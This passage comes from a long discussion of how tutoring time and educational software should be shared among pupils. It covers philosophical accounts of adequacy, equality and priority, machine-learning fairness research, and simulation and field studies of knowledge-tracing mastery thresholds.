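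Their standard is demanding. Satz wants poorer children to learn enough that they don't feel inferior or defer to those with power over them. Anderson wants future members of elites to understand the people whose lives they will affect, so Ben could score 95 in mathematics and still have an inadequate education. Anderson's academic minimum is enough preparation to complete a serious four-year college degree. Above that level, parents may seek as much education as they like for their children, and the school has no reason to hold anyone back.

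Adequacy differs from the threshold goal, under which the tutor helped Cara and Dev and left Ana where she was. If every child has a claim to an adequate education, Ana still has that claim even though teaching her takes more time. But Satz and Anderson's standard alone doesn't determine whom the tutor should help first when there isn't time for all three. It is also hard to apply to pupils whose disabilities mean they will never reach it, since a duty to get them there would be impossible to fulfil.

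Brighouse and Swift raise a different problem for the view that justice requires only an adequate education for every child. Suppose every child already has one and the school system unexpectedly receives more money. On this view, the government could spend all of it on programmes for the highest achievers, most of them from comfortable families, and do nothing unjust. Brighouse and Swift think fairness gives at least some reason to spend it on children with below-average prospects, even if other reasons turn out to be stronger.

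Defenders can reply that an adequate level isn't fixed. What a person needs to know to serve on a jury or get into college depends partly on what everyone else knows, so the standard rises as others learn more. If tutoring for better-off pupils raises the level that colleges expect, Ana's old education may no longer be adequate, and the school owes her more. This answers part of the worry about positional goods, but only where the gap leaves someone below the standard. Two pupils who are both well prepared for college can still compete for one place on unequal terms, and Brighouse and Swift want a theory of justice to recognise that unfairness.

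### Total benefit and the able pupil

Aiming for the greatest total benefit is attractive because it counts every child's gain equally and avoids putting teaching time where it does little good. Brighouse discusses a version by the philosopher John Wilson, in which resources go to those who can make the most use of them. This doesn't favour all able pupils. A brilliant child who is hard to manage may lose out to a less able but docile one, and so may a clever child who speaks a language few teachers know. Brighouse objects that every child has a strong interest in being able to achieve something academically, and that a school can't ignore how achievement affects who gets other rewards.

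Maximizing total benefit can also favour the weaker pupil. If learning to handle money would change Ana's life and a little more algebra would hardly affect Ben's, an hour spent teaching Ana does more good, even if the same hour would raise Ben's test score more. A school that measures benefit by test points has therefore already made a moral choice.

Able pupils may have their own claim to teaching effort, regardless of how efficient it is to teach them. Anderson calls the development of human talents "a great intrinsic good", for the person who has them and for others. Many people think the state owes talented children an education for their own sake, even if educating them does nothing for the worst-off. Ben spends as many years in school as Ana, and if he has to sit through lessons on fractions he learned two years ago, the school is taking up part of his childhood without teaching him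 anything.

A duty to take each child as far as possible has no stopping point, because almost any child could go further with more teaching. Ms. Higgins's duty to the worst reader has the same problem. The political theorist Amy Gutmann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, observes that using education to maximize children's life chances would mean giving up other things that public money pays for. It is also impossible to know how far a child could go. Satz points out that developed talent depends on what schools offer, so a society that cut its advanced mathematics courses would soon have fewer people who seemed suited to them. A more modest duty, to ensure that each child keeps learning something worthwhile, is easier to defend and to meet.

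Brighouse adds a practical argument for programmes for gifted pupils. In many American districts, schools can serve the bottom third well only if parents of the top third keep supporting the schools. Even people who care mainly about Ana therefore have a reason to provide something for Ben, though this argument depends on local politics and does not address what he deserves.

### What parents may do and schools may not

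A father who reads to his daughter at bedtime gives her an advantage at school, but he has no duty to read to the neighbours' children as well. A public school teacher who saved the best lessons for a favourite pupil would be doing wrong, because the two relationships have different purposes. Brighouse and Swift regard close relationships between parents and children as among the most important human goods, and such relationships involve special care for one's own child. They would reject compulsory schooling for 12 hours a day, 50 weeks a year, from age two and a half, even if it were the only way to give every child an adequate education.

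A public school acts for the state, which owes all its citizens equal concern and requires children to attend school. Equal concern can allow unequal hours, but if Ana gets eight of the tutor's 12 hours, the school should be able to give Ben's parents a reason that doesn't treat him as less important.

A private tutor is an intermediate case. The tutor has agreed to work for one family and has no similar duty to the child next door. But the parents are buying an advantage, and they still have to justify it. Brighouse and Swift allow parents to favour their children in ways that a close relationship needs. This covers bedtime stories but usually not a paid mathematics tutor, even if both help the child equally. They make an exception for parents whose children would otherwise get less than an equal education. On this view, Ana's parents may hire a tutor if her schooling has been poor, but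 Ben's parents have a much weaker case if he already has better opportunities than most.

Satz rejects the distinction. Many parents pay for lessons because they value learning or because their child is bored, not to get ahead of anyone. A rule against paying is also hardest on couples who both work and have no time to teach their children themselves. Brighouse and Swift concede that the rule can be unfair to such parents, but think that children's interest in fair opportunity outweighs it. They add that parents who love learning for its own sake could promote it for children who have less. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that it can be very hard to tell whether a particular advantage really belongs to family life. A mother who teaches her son algebra at home may be doing it to be close to him, to prepare him for an exam, or both.

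### Weighing several values at once

Most of these writers accept more than one principle, so they need a way to combine them. Brighouse and Swift propose a method in *Educational Goods* (2018), written with the social scientists Helen Ladd and Susanna Loeb. They start with what education should give people, including the capacity for personal autonomy and for healthy relationships as well as economic productivity. They then treat equality, adequacy and benefit to the less advantaged as separate values for judging how these goods are distributed. Other values, such as parents' interests and the quality of childhood, can count against a policy that produces these goods and distributes them well. Decision-makers identify which values a choice affects, use evidence to predict how each option would affect them, and then judge which option is best overall.

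A school dividing the 12 hours between Ana and Ben would first ask what the hours are for. If Ana can't yet manage everyday arithmetic, adequacy and benefit to the less advantaged both favour her. A competitive exam next month would strengthen the case for narrowing the gap. The quality of her childhood might count against giving her all 12 hours if that meant spending every free afternoon on the subject she likes least. Brighouse similarly argues that frequent testing might raise low achievers' scores but still not be worth it if it made their school days miserable.

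The school would also consider how much each hour moved from Ben to Ana lowers the total gain. The first hour barely lowers it, so people who favour Ana for reasons of equality, priority or adequacy can all accept that move. They would disagree about moving later hours, which lowers the total much more.

This method doesn't produce the weights, and people who share the same values can still be unsure how to apply them. Brighouse and Swift discuss an Amsterdam study that found disadvantaged children of immigrants did better academically in segregated schools than in mixed ones. Segregation seemed to improve these children's chances of getting good jobs, but it also meant they grew up apart from their future fellow citizens. Brighouse and Swift write that the right choice is not obvious to them.

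## What fairness research in machine learning contributes

A developer who wants to build one of these values into a tutor will find a large technical literature on fairness and free software for applying it. But most of the measures in this literature compare how well a model predicts for different groups. A school dividing a tutor's time between Ana and Ben wants to know how much each will learn. A model can predict both children's answers equally well regardless of which child gets the help.

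### Fair predictions and fair outcomes

Kizilcec and Lee divide the work of a predictive system into three steps: collecting data, learning a model from the data, and acting on the model's predictions. Most common fairness measures concern the second step. One requires the model to make errors equally often for each group. Another, equal opportunity, requires it to identify the same share of the people it should identify in each group, such as pupils who will fail without help. Demographic parity comes closer to a rule for allocating help, because it requires the system to select the same share of each group. But it doesn't measure what pupils learn once they have a place in a tutoring programme.

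Kizilcec and Lee describe three ways a tool can help everyone, which differ in their effect on the gap between groups, something these measures leave out. Suppose pupils like Ana average 40 and pupils like Ben average 70. One tool raises them to 52 and 74, narrowing the gap to 22 points. A second raises them to 50 and 80, leaving the gap at 30, and a third raises them to 46 and 88, widening it to 42. The model inside each tool could be equally accurate for both groups. Kizilcec and Lee think most people would find the third result less fair than the second, and that some would prefer the first even though its total gain is the smallest. They also report that most studies of educational technology fit the third pattern, in which the gap widens. The studies they cite for this date from 1998 to 2013, long before tutors built on language models, and Kizilcec and Lee list some newer exceptions.

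### Removing a gap from the model

A common remedy for unfairness is to delete information about group membership from what a model has learned. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, tested this on models of student learning. Their models describe each student with a short list of numbers, such as the recent share of correct answers and a measure of engagement. They found the combination of numbers that best separated two groups of students and deleted it, along with three related combinations, from every part of the model that could restore it.

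The records came from two mathematics platforms, ASSISTments and Eedi, and from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The table gives gaps in average performance, in points out of 100, for students whose records were not used to train the models.

| Records | Groups compared | Observed gap | Predicted by original model | Predicted after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Higher- and lower-scoring schools | 5.7 | 5.2 | −0.01 |
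| Eedi | Pupils not eligible and eligible for financial support | 8.5 | 8.0 | −0.05 |
| Open University | Students from less and more deprived areas | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.13 |
| Open University | Students without and with a disability | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.01 |

After the deletion, the models predicted almost no gap, although the students' actual results were the same as before. The predictions also became less accurate. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that making the average prediction equal for two groups adds at least this much squared error to the best possible predictor:

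p₀p₁Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of students in the two groups, Δ is the gap that the best predictor would show, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's information explains. On Eedi, the proportions are 0.74 and 0.26, Δ is about 0.072 and R² is only 0.017, so the added error is about 0.06. The added error would be only slightly higher, at 0.0625, if the model ignored everything known about each student and predicted the overall average for all of them.

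The model contains only a weak signal of which pupils are eligible for financial support, but deleting it does a lot of damage because the signal comes from how much pupils know, which the model also uses to predict their answers. Deleting the same number of combinations that had little to do with eligibility or knowledge did almost no damage.

The errors can also deprive poor pupils of help. Suppose a quarter of a school's pupils are poor and get 55% of questions right, while the rest get 65%. A model required to predict the same average for both groups would predict 62.5%. If the tutor offers help to anyone whose predicted success is below 60%, this requirement would stop a typical poor pupil from getting help. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that such a tutor would also set these pupils exercises that are too hard and end their practice too early.

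A deletion can also fail to remove the gap it targets. In a neural network for knowledge tracing, deleting the group signal from its internal record of each Eedi pupil left 61% of the predicted gap. The network also used the skill that the next question tested, and the two groups tended to get questions on different skills. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the gap, but the network became worse at predicting which answers would be right. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

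### What the deletion did to simulated students

Hounzinhin and colleagues tested how deleting the group signal affects learning by simulating classes of 150 students in two groups, usually with one group at a disadvantage. A program used the model to set how much help each student got over 25 turns. In all 24 settings where the groups learned differently, deleting the signal lowered one group's final knowledge. Across all 28 settings, it widened the knowledge gap in 19 and narrowed it in five, but knowledge fell in those five.

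Much of this harm arose because the altered program gave less help overall. When every version gave about the same amount of help and aimed for the highest average knowledge, the deletion made almost no difference. Under a second objective, which also penalized a separate "disparity" score for each student, the deletion still lowered average knowledge from 0.79 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, and widened the gap between the groups from 0.29 to 0.42.

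The choice of objective mattered more than the deletion. Even a program given the simulator's equations, when set to maximize the average, left the disadvantaged group at 0.41 and the other at 0.92. When the researchers doubled the disadvantage, the program stopped helping that group, and the group's knowledge fell to zero. This is an extreme case of what maximizing average gains permits, and it comes from a simulation the researchers designed.

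Hounzinhin and colleagues also had the program target the knowledge gap directly, while forbidding any plan that lowered either group's predicted average. This narrowed the gap by 0.10 to 0.18 but needed 9–14% more help. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked at least as well. Without the rule or extra help, the program narrowed the gap by about as much, partly by lowering the leading group by 0.05 to 0.09. They call this levelling down, but the other group must have gained, since the gap shrank by more than the leading group lost. This result is closer to moving an hour of the tutor's time from Ben to Ana than to turning away the volunteer who can teach only Ben.

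These simulations involved no real students, so their effect sizes are weak evidence about any school. The results on real records are better evidence that deletion hides gaps. Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping predictions accurate for each group and putting fairness into the rule that decides who gets help. That can require knowing each pupil's group, but Eedi had recorded eligibility for financial support for only 29% of its pupils.

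### Helping the worst-served group

Minimax fairness drops the requirement that groups be equal and tries to make the worst-served group's result as good as possible. Imagine three versions of a tutor that predict pupils' answers wrongly at these rates:

| Version | Errors for group 1 | Errors for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 18% | 27% |

A developer who wants equal error rates has to choose B, although C is better for both groups. Minimax fairness selects C because its worst error rate is the lowest. If only A and B are available, minimax ranks them equally, since the worst rate is 30% in both. It therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, such as comparing the next-worst group, to avoid levelling down.

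In tutoring, the "worst-served" pupil could be the one with the least accurate predictions, the lowest final score or the smallest gain, and these may be different pupils. Raising the lowest final score as much as possible means giving Ana all 12 shared hours, while doing the same for the smallest gain means giving her 7.7. Better predictions for the worst-predicted group may help neither child if the school doesn't change how it uses those predictions.

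### When equal rates leave everyone worse off

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat each prediction as a decision about who receives something valuable. They show that one can work out the welfare weights that would justify any set of such decisions. The weights are inversely proportional to what each person would gain from a little more, the same condition that held for the best division of tutoring hours. When Ana and Ben get six hours each, she is gaining 0.61 points an hour and he is gaining 0.82. A school that thinks this division is best therefore values her points a third more than his, even if it chose equal hours to avoid taking sides.

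In their main result, Hu and Chen prove that tightening a cap on the difference between two groups can leave both with fewer favourable decisions. They found cases of this in census data on women and men. For example, a college that offers extra tutoring to 30% of one group and 20% of another might tighten its cap and end up offering it to 18% and 17%. This can happen even when the software is as accurate as the cap allows. As the cap tightens, people near the line between yes and no cross it one after another, some of them from yes to no.

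Their proof covers one family of classifiers and a mathematical stand-in for equal rates, though they argue that the problem is more general. The proof also requires the number of favourable decisions to vary. If the college has 50 tutoring places and always fills them, a stricter cap can move places from one group to the other but can't leave both groups with fewer.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain why fairness software so often lowers the better-off group's results. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms would be unacceptable, the developers can still close any remaining gap by marking some white patients as low-risk.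 The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

Software that must equalize two groups' rates while staying as accurate as possible tends to raise the lower rate and reduce the higher one. This is because changing the decisions it is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and each group has some of those. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They acknowledge that these results can't show whether the losses were necessary, but they object that researchers usually report only the difference between groups, which hides who was made worse off.

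Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. Suppose a school's warning system catches 80 of every 100 struggling pupils in one year group and 60 in another. Equalizing the rates at 70 would miss ten more pupils in the first group. A minimum of 70 would require the same improvement in the second group and leave the first at 80. The minimum is an easy choice if a warning only unlocks more practice software. If each warning takes an hour of a human tutor's time, the school must again decide whose hours to cut to help the extra ten pupils in the second group.

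### Putting equity into the tutor's objective

Holstein and Doroudi observe that tutoring software often produces larger gains for pupils who start with more knowledge, so a system can look good for each pupil while widening gaps across a school. They propose that developers include results for the class, school, district or region in the tutor's objective, alongside each pupil's learning.

They then raise the obvious objection that software does good when it helps advanced pupils reach their potential sooner, and that it may be wrong to hold those pupils back just to stop a gap from growing. On this view, narrowing gaps is only one of education's goals.

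How far the objection applies depends on the formula, which Holstein and Doroudi don't specify. A simple version for Ana and Ben, with final scores A and B, would maximize the average score minus a penalty for the gap:

(A + B)/2 − γ(B − A) = (½ + γ)A + (½ − γ)B

As long as Ana is behind, this is a weighted sum of their scores. If γ is 1/6, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so Ana's points count double. Ben's progress still adds to the total, so a tutor following this formula would never stop him from practising on his own. If γ is more than 1/2, Ben's weight is negative and the tutor can raise the total by holding him back. So a mild gap penalty works like priority weighting, and the objection is decisive only against a severe one. A mild penalty can still leave Ben with less of a shared tutor's time, and someone who thinks his points should count as much as Ana's will object to that too.

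Holstein and Doroudi reply that good design can soften some of these trade-offs. For this, they suggest that faster pupils get enrichment instead of acceleration, perhaps by helping struggling classmates. Ben keeps learning, and the teacher can still teach the class together.

But enrichment doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If the school's test covers only the shared chapter, much of what Ben learns won't show up in his score, and the gap will look smaller than it is. He may also prefer next year's algebra to a deeper treatment of fractions, or need it for an entrance exam. When he helps Ana, he spends his lesson time partly for her benefit. He may learn from explaining, but the school should check that he does.

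### Choosing by need or by expected benefit

Fairness measures usually don't show whether help does the most good for the people who need it most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tests this outside tutoring, using an experiment with more than 53,000 college students on reminders to renew financial-aid applications before a non-binding deadline. In one year, 37% of students filed early without a reminder, and reminding everyone raised that share by 6.4 percentage points.

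They then estimated what would happen if the college could remind only half the students. Picking those least likely to file on their own, as a college that goes by need might do, turned out to be detrimental. The best choice was students with a middling chance of filing, and reminding the best-chosen half achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. They estimated that reminders raised early filing by about 9.6 percentage points among the chosen students and 3.2 among the others.

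A likely reason is that students who were almost certain to file had little room to improve, while those who were very unlikely to file had problems that a reminder couldn't solve. Tutoring can do more than a reminder about a pupil's underlying difficulty, and learning isn't a single yes-or-no act, so the finding doesn't show that pupils in the middle gain most from a tutor. But for tutoring too, predicting who will fail is different from predicting who will benefit, and many school warning systems predict only failure.

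In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice in a charity's cash-transfer programme in Kenya. Aid programmes often use easily observed facts to predict which households are poorest. The researchers asked whether those households also gain most from the money, since the circumstances of the very poorest may keep them from making full use of it. They used machine learning to predict both how deprived a household was and how much a transfer would help it, then compared ways of choosing recipients under standard measures of social welfare. They found that choosing on deprivation alone was unattractive unless the decision-maker had extremely redistributive preferences.

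The school's own formula gives each student's points a weight of s^(−ε), so a stronger preference for lower scorers means a higher ε. With scores of 40 and 70, Ana's points count for more than twice Ben's only when ε is above about 1.24. If Ben would gain twice as many points as Ana from the next hour, a school with a lower ε should give it to him, even though she is further behind. If Ana would gain more, as the Taipei results for beginners suggest she might, any ε of zero or above favours giving the hour to her, the student who is also further behind.

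Estimates of benefit are harder to get than estimates of need. Haushofer and colleagues warn in a 2022 working paper that simpler prediction models could lead a planner to different conclusions about whom to help. Athey and colleagues found that predictions of who would file for financial aid were accurate but used the wrong criterion, and that direct estimates of benefit were less accurate. They recommend combining the two. Benefit is also hard to estimate from a tutor's records, which show how Ana did after a hint but not how she would have done without it. To find out which pupils a hint helps, someone has to randomly vary who gets one, so some pupils will go without help that might have been useful for a while.

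## Simulations of how tutoring software decides when a learner has practised enough

When Ana and Ben each have their own tutoring software, it doesn't have to divide hours between them, but it still decides when each has practised a skill enough to move on. Ana may start the next topic without a skill she needs if it stops her too early, and Ben will keep practising one he has already learned if it stops him too late. Much of the evidence on how stopping rules treat different learners comes from simulations. Researchers use artificial learners because they can know exactly when each one has learned the skill, which they can't know about a real child.

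### Fixing the standard and varying the time

Ordinary teaching gives every pupil about the same time on a topic, and pupils end up knowing different amounts. Mastery learning holds every pupil to the same standard and lets the time vary. In the usual version, described in Davis and Sorrell's *Mastery Learning in Public Schools* (1995), pupils take a test at the end of each unit, and those who score below about 80% get more help and try again before they go on. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom popularized the idea from 1968. He predicted that 95% of pupils taught this way would reach a level that only the top 5% had reached before.

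Bloom (1978) expected slower students to need perhaps five times as long as faster ones at first. Suppose a unit takes Ben two hours and Ana ten. If the class waits for everyone to pass, Ben waits eight hours. If he moves on, he can finish five units while Ana finishes one, though they know each finished unit equally well. *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, a review of research on mastery learning in classrooms, calls this the "coverage versus mastery dilemma".

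Bloom thought the difference in time would shrink as slower pupils built up firm foundations. Davis and Sorrell review mixed evidence on this. In an experiment by Arlin, who later wrote *Time, Equality, and Mastery Learning* (1984), and Webster, pupils taught for mastery learned more, both in total and per hour, but spent 40.9 minutes on each chapter, compared with 20.8 for the other pupils. A later review of 108 evaluations found no significant increase in time spent. The average gain was about 0.5 SD, a quarter of what Bloom's prediction implied, with larger gains for low-aptitude students.

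When software runs at each pupil's own speed, Ben does not have to wait. The software also replaces the unit test with a continuous estimate of what each pupil knows, so whether Ana really reaches the standard depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Estimating knowledge from answers

The most common method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four probabilities for each skill:

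- p₀: the learner knows the skill before practising it
- t: a learner who doesn't know it learns it from one exercise
- g: a learner who doesn't know it guesses the right answer
- s: a learner who knows it slips and answers wrongly

Let p be the current estimate that the learner knows the skill. After each answer, the software first works out how likely it is, given that answer, that the learner already knew the skill. Call this k:

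after a right answer, k = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer, k = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that the learner learned the skill from the exercise itself:

new p = k + (1 − k)t

In this example, the initial probability that Ana knows the skill (p₀) is 0.071. If she doesn't know it, she has a 0.096 chance of learning it at each exercise (t) and a 0.209 chance of guessing the right answer (g). If she does know it, she has a 0.203 chance of answering wrong by mistake (s). If she gets the first exercise right, the probability that she already knew the skill (k) is 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.194), or about 0.23. Including the chance that she has just learned it, the new estimate is 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.096, or about 0.30. A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.66. If she gets the third exercise wrong, it falls to 0.39. If she gets the third and fourth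 right, it rises to 0.89 and then 0.97, and practice stops because the estimate has passed the usual mastery threshold of 0.95.

### One model for slow and fast learners

*Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) was the first paper to test explicitly whether knowledge tracing is equitable. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, with a 5% chance of learning the skill from each exercise, and fast learners, with a 30% chance. Both groups started without the skill and had a 20% chance of guessing correctly and a 20% chance of slipping. They then fitted one model to a mixture of the two groups, as a company might for all its users, and it estimated a 9.6% chance of learning from each exercise.

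The same answers are weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a slow learner. The table shows the formulas' results for a learner who gets every exercise right from the start.

| Right answers so far | Shared model's estimate | True probability, slow learner | True probability, fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
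| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The shared model ends practice after four right answers for both slow and fast learners. About one in six slow learners with that record would still lack the skill, compared with one in a hundred fast learners.

Doroudi and Brunskill ran 5,000 learners of each kind through several stopping rules. Surplus exercises are those a learner did after learning the skill.

| Stopping rule | Slow learners left without the skill | Fast learners left without the skill | Surplus exercises, slow | Surplus exercises, fast |
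|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Even the shared model was much better than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A tutor that gave everyone a fixed number of exercises would have to give about 46 surplus exercises on average to make the gap between the groups as small as the shared model did.

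The three-in-a-row rule did worst. A slow learner takes 20 exercises on average to learn the skill and a fast one about three, so the slow learner has many more chances to guess correctly three times in a row before learning it. Requiring five in a row nearly closes the gap but more than doubles everyone's surplus practice.

The correct models narrow the gap partly by making fast learners worse off. Fast learners' failure rate rises from 0.3% to 2.0% because they lose the extra practice that had kept it low. Doroudi and Brunskill point out that a 95% threshold accepts a failure rate of up to 5%, and anyone who finds that too high can raise the threshold. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement because it means weighing pupils' time against the chance that some of them leave without the skill.

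The table also shows that extra practice does more good for slow learners. Moving from the shared model to five in a row adds about five exercises per learner in each group. That is roughly 100 exercises for each additional slow learner who gets the skill, and about 1,700 for each additional fast one. So if Ana is a slow learner of this kind, a school that only wanted the highest average would lengthen her practice long before Ben's.

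A failure rate of 5.5% per skill adds up over a course. If the failures were independent, only 32% of slow learners would master all the skills in a 20-skill course, compared with 94% of fast learners. The difference could be larger where later skills build on earlier ones.

### When the model of learning is wrong

Giving each group its own model works only if the model describes learning correctly. Doroudi and Brunskill's second simulation drops the assumption that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't. Here, the chance of a right answer rises a little with every exercise:

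chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γn))

Here, n is the number of exercises so far, θ is the learner's starting ability, and γ is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. A typical learner in this simulation starts with a 12% chance of answering correctly.

Knowledge tracing declared mastery when slow learners had only a 49% chance of getting the next exercise right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Using a separate model for each group left the same 11-point gap, with chances of 45% and 56%. When the software instead required five right answers in a row, the chances were 67% and 76%.

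The method went wrong because it had to fit gradual improvement with a model in which learning happens all at once. The best fit assumed that learners who know the skill still answer incorrectly more than 40% of the time, so the software treats getting half the answers right as a sign of mastery. This harms slow learners more because they spend longer at middling levels, where a short run of right answers can end their practice.

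There is some evidence of both failures among real students. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced knowledge tracing in 1994, found that below-average students got less practice than they needed and above-average students got more. They then adjusted the model to each student. But Doroudi and Brunskill report that in later experiments weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material.

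In the simulation, a stopping rule based on the gradual model brought both groups to about 96%. By the formula, a typical slow learner needs about 99 exercises to reach 95%, and a typical fast learner needs 49. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried the same method on their original all-or-nothing learners, almost everyone learned the skill, but slow learners did 19 more exercises than they needed and fast learners did 10 more. In that case, a more cautious rule kept Ana from stopping early mainly by taking more of her time.

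### Two meanings of "equitable"

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable when different groups reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes them. They say that this is a value judgement and that others may define equity differently. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, instead call a tutor equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student.

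The first definition is a form of gap closing, and the second is close to individual maximization. Giving everyone dozens of extra exercises could satisfy the first but would violate the second, because it wastes Ben's time. If a software update saved Ben ten hours and left Ana's lessons unchanged, the tutor would become more equitable under the second definition, even though Ben could use those hours to get further ahead.

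Tschiatschek and colleagues also built a tutor that, like the Taipei system, estimates how fast each student learns. It starts with two possibilities, slow and fast, and gives more weight to whichever better predicts the student's answers. It carries those weights over to the next skill. They tested it on simulated learners like Doroudi and Brunskill's, with 20 skills to teach.

| Tutor | Skills learned, slow | Exercises, slow | Skills learned, fast | Exercises, fast |
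|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Model that adapts to the student | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

The adaptive model closed the skill gap between slow and fast learners but widened the gap in how long they practised. With it, slow learners did 26 more exercises and learned slightly more, while fast learners did 50 fewer and learned slightly less. The test favoured the model because each learner's speed was the same on all 20 skills and the tutor was given the two speeds in advance. The model still did well with learners of an intermediate speed that it had not been given.

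Another of their simulations shows that equally accurate predictions for two groups don't guarantee equal learning. They chose a model that predicted each group's next answer about equally well, with accuracy scores of 0.672 and 0.673. A tutor using this model taught the first group 29% of the skills and the second 75%. It gave both groups about three exercises per skill, but the first group needed about 15 and the second about five. With a correct model for each group, both learned 96% of the skills.

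### Reading ability and real records

Pupils in real classes differ in ways that simulations leave out unless someone thinks to include them. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (2025), by Stinar, Lee and colleagues, uses records from 8,549 students who used MATHia, an American mathematics tutor that relies on knowledge tracing. It compares the quarter of students with the lowest estimated reading ability to the rest.

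In the 2021–22 records, the weaker readers answered correctly on the first attempt 68.7% of the time, while the knowledge-tracing models predicted 70.8%. For the other students, the actual rate was 77.6% and the predicted rate was 75.2%. The models therefore slightly overestimated the weaker readers' performance and slightly underestimated that of the rest, the same direction of error that Corbett and Anderson had found. The next year's records showed the same pattern, with smaller errors.

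Results differed widely between skills, which the averages do not show. On one skill involving exponents, the models predicted mastery 26 percentage points less often for weaker readers. Stinar and colleagues found lower predictions for weaker readers on 36 of the 50 skills they examined, which they count as bias. But weaker readers also gave fewer right answers, so some of the lower predictions may be correct. Giving some training records more weight than others, a common remedy, changed almost nothing.

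They suggest modelling reading as a separate skill. If Ana can handle exponents but struggles with the wording of the questions, a tutor without such a model will give her more exponent problems. To reach the same exponent score as other learners, she would then have to do extra practice that doesn't address her difficulty.

### Forgetting and giving up

The simulated learners also never forget a skill or abandon a topic. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, tested two stopping rules on real learners, who do both. The researchers work for ALEKS, a program with more than 7 million users in American schools and colleges. From April 2023 to November 2024, ALEKS randomly assigned some topics a high threshold, which learners could pass with three right answers in a row, and others a low one, which they could pass with two in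 a row.

The high threshold took an average of 6.6 minutes per topic, compared with 5.1 for the lower one, and learners completed slightly fewer topics (78.9% compared with 80.9%). Learners who had faced the high threshold did better when a completed topic came up again in a later test, but mostly by less than two percentage points. The advantage shrank over time.

Learners who began a topic with a wrong answer benefited more from the high threshold. They later answered 58% of test questions correctly after the high threshold and 55% after the low one, but they completed fewer topics, 77.0% compared with 79.9%. Multiplying the two rates suggests roughly that, of every 100 topics begun, they would complete and still remember about 45 with the high threshold and 44 with the low one. The two rates come from different samples, so a difference of one topic means little. These learners spent an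 average of 9.0 minutes per topic under the high threshold and 7.3 under the low one.

In the simulations, more practice always helped slow learners because the simulated learners always finished it. A stricter rule, which requires more practice, also gives real learners who are struggling more chances to give up, and in this trial that cancelled much of the benefit. The trial compared only two fairly similar rules, so it can't show what a much stricter one would do.

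### How much do learning rates differ?

How much extra time Ana needs depends on whether she is behind because she started with less knowledge or because she learns less from each exercise. Koedinger and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (2023), using 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 learners in 27 datasets. They defined mastery of a skill as an 80% chance of answering correctly. A learner at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 exercises to reach mastery, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. A learner at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed eight exercises, and one at the 75th percentile needed seven.

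Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern among more than 15,000 MATHia students, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found it among college chemistry students. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, found it on Campus AI, their own company's platform, where language models write the exercises. There, the figures were about 12 and three exercises when students were compared by starting knowledge, and eight and seven when they were compared by learning rate.

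The model measures "learning rate" in a narrow sense, as progress in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Critique of Paper*, a blog reply to Koedinger and colleagues, argues that if one student needs 13 questions and another three or four, most people would say the second learns faster. That is a fair objection to headlines about everyone learning at the same speed, but it doesn't affect the finding that the difference in questions needed comes mainly from where the two students start.

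Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They reproduced the original result on 26 of the 27 datasets. Then they kept only each learner's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 datasets. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed.

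One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted through hundreds of attempts looks flatter than one fitted through ten. Tutors also stop giving practice to learners who succeed, so the longest records come disproportionately from those who struggle. Both effects can hide real differences in how fast people learn.

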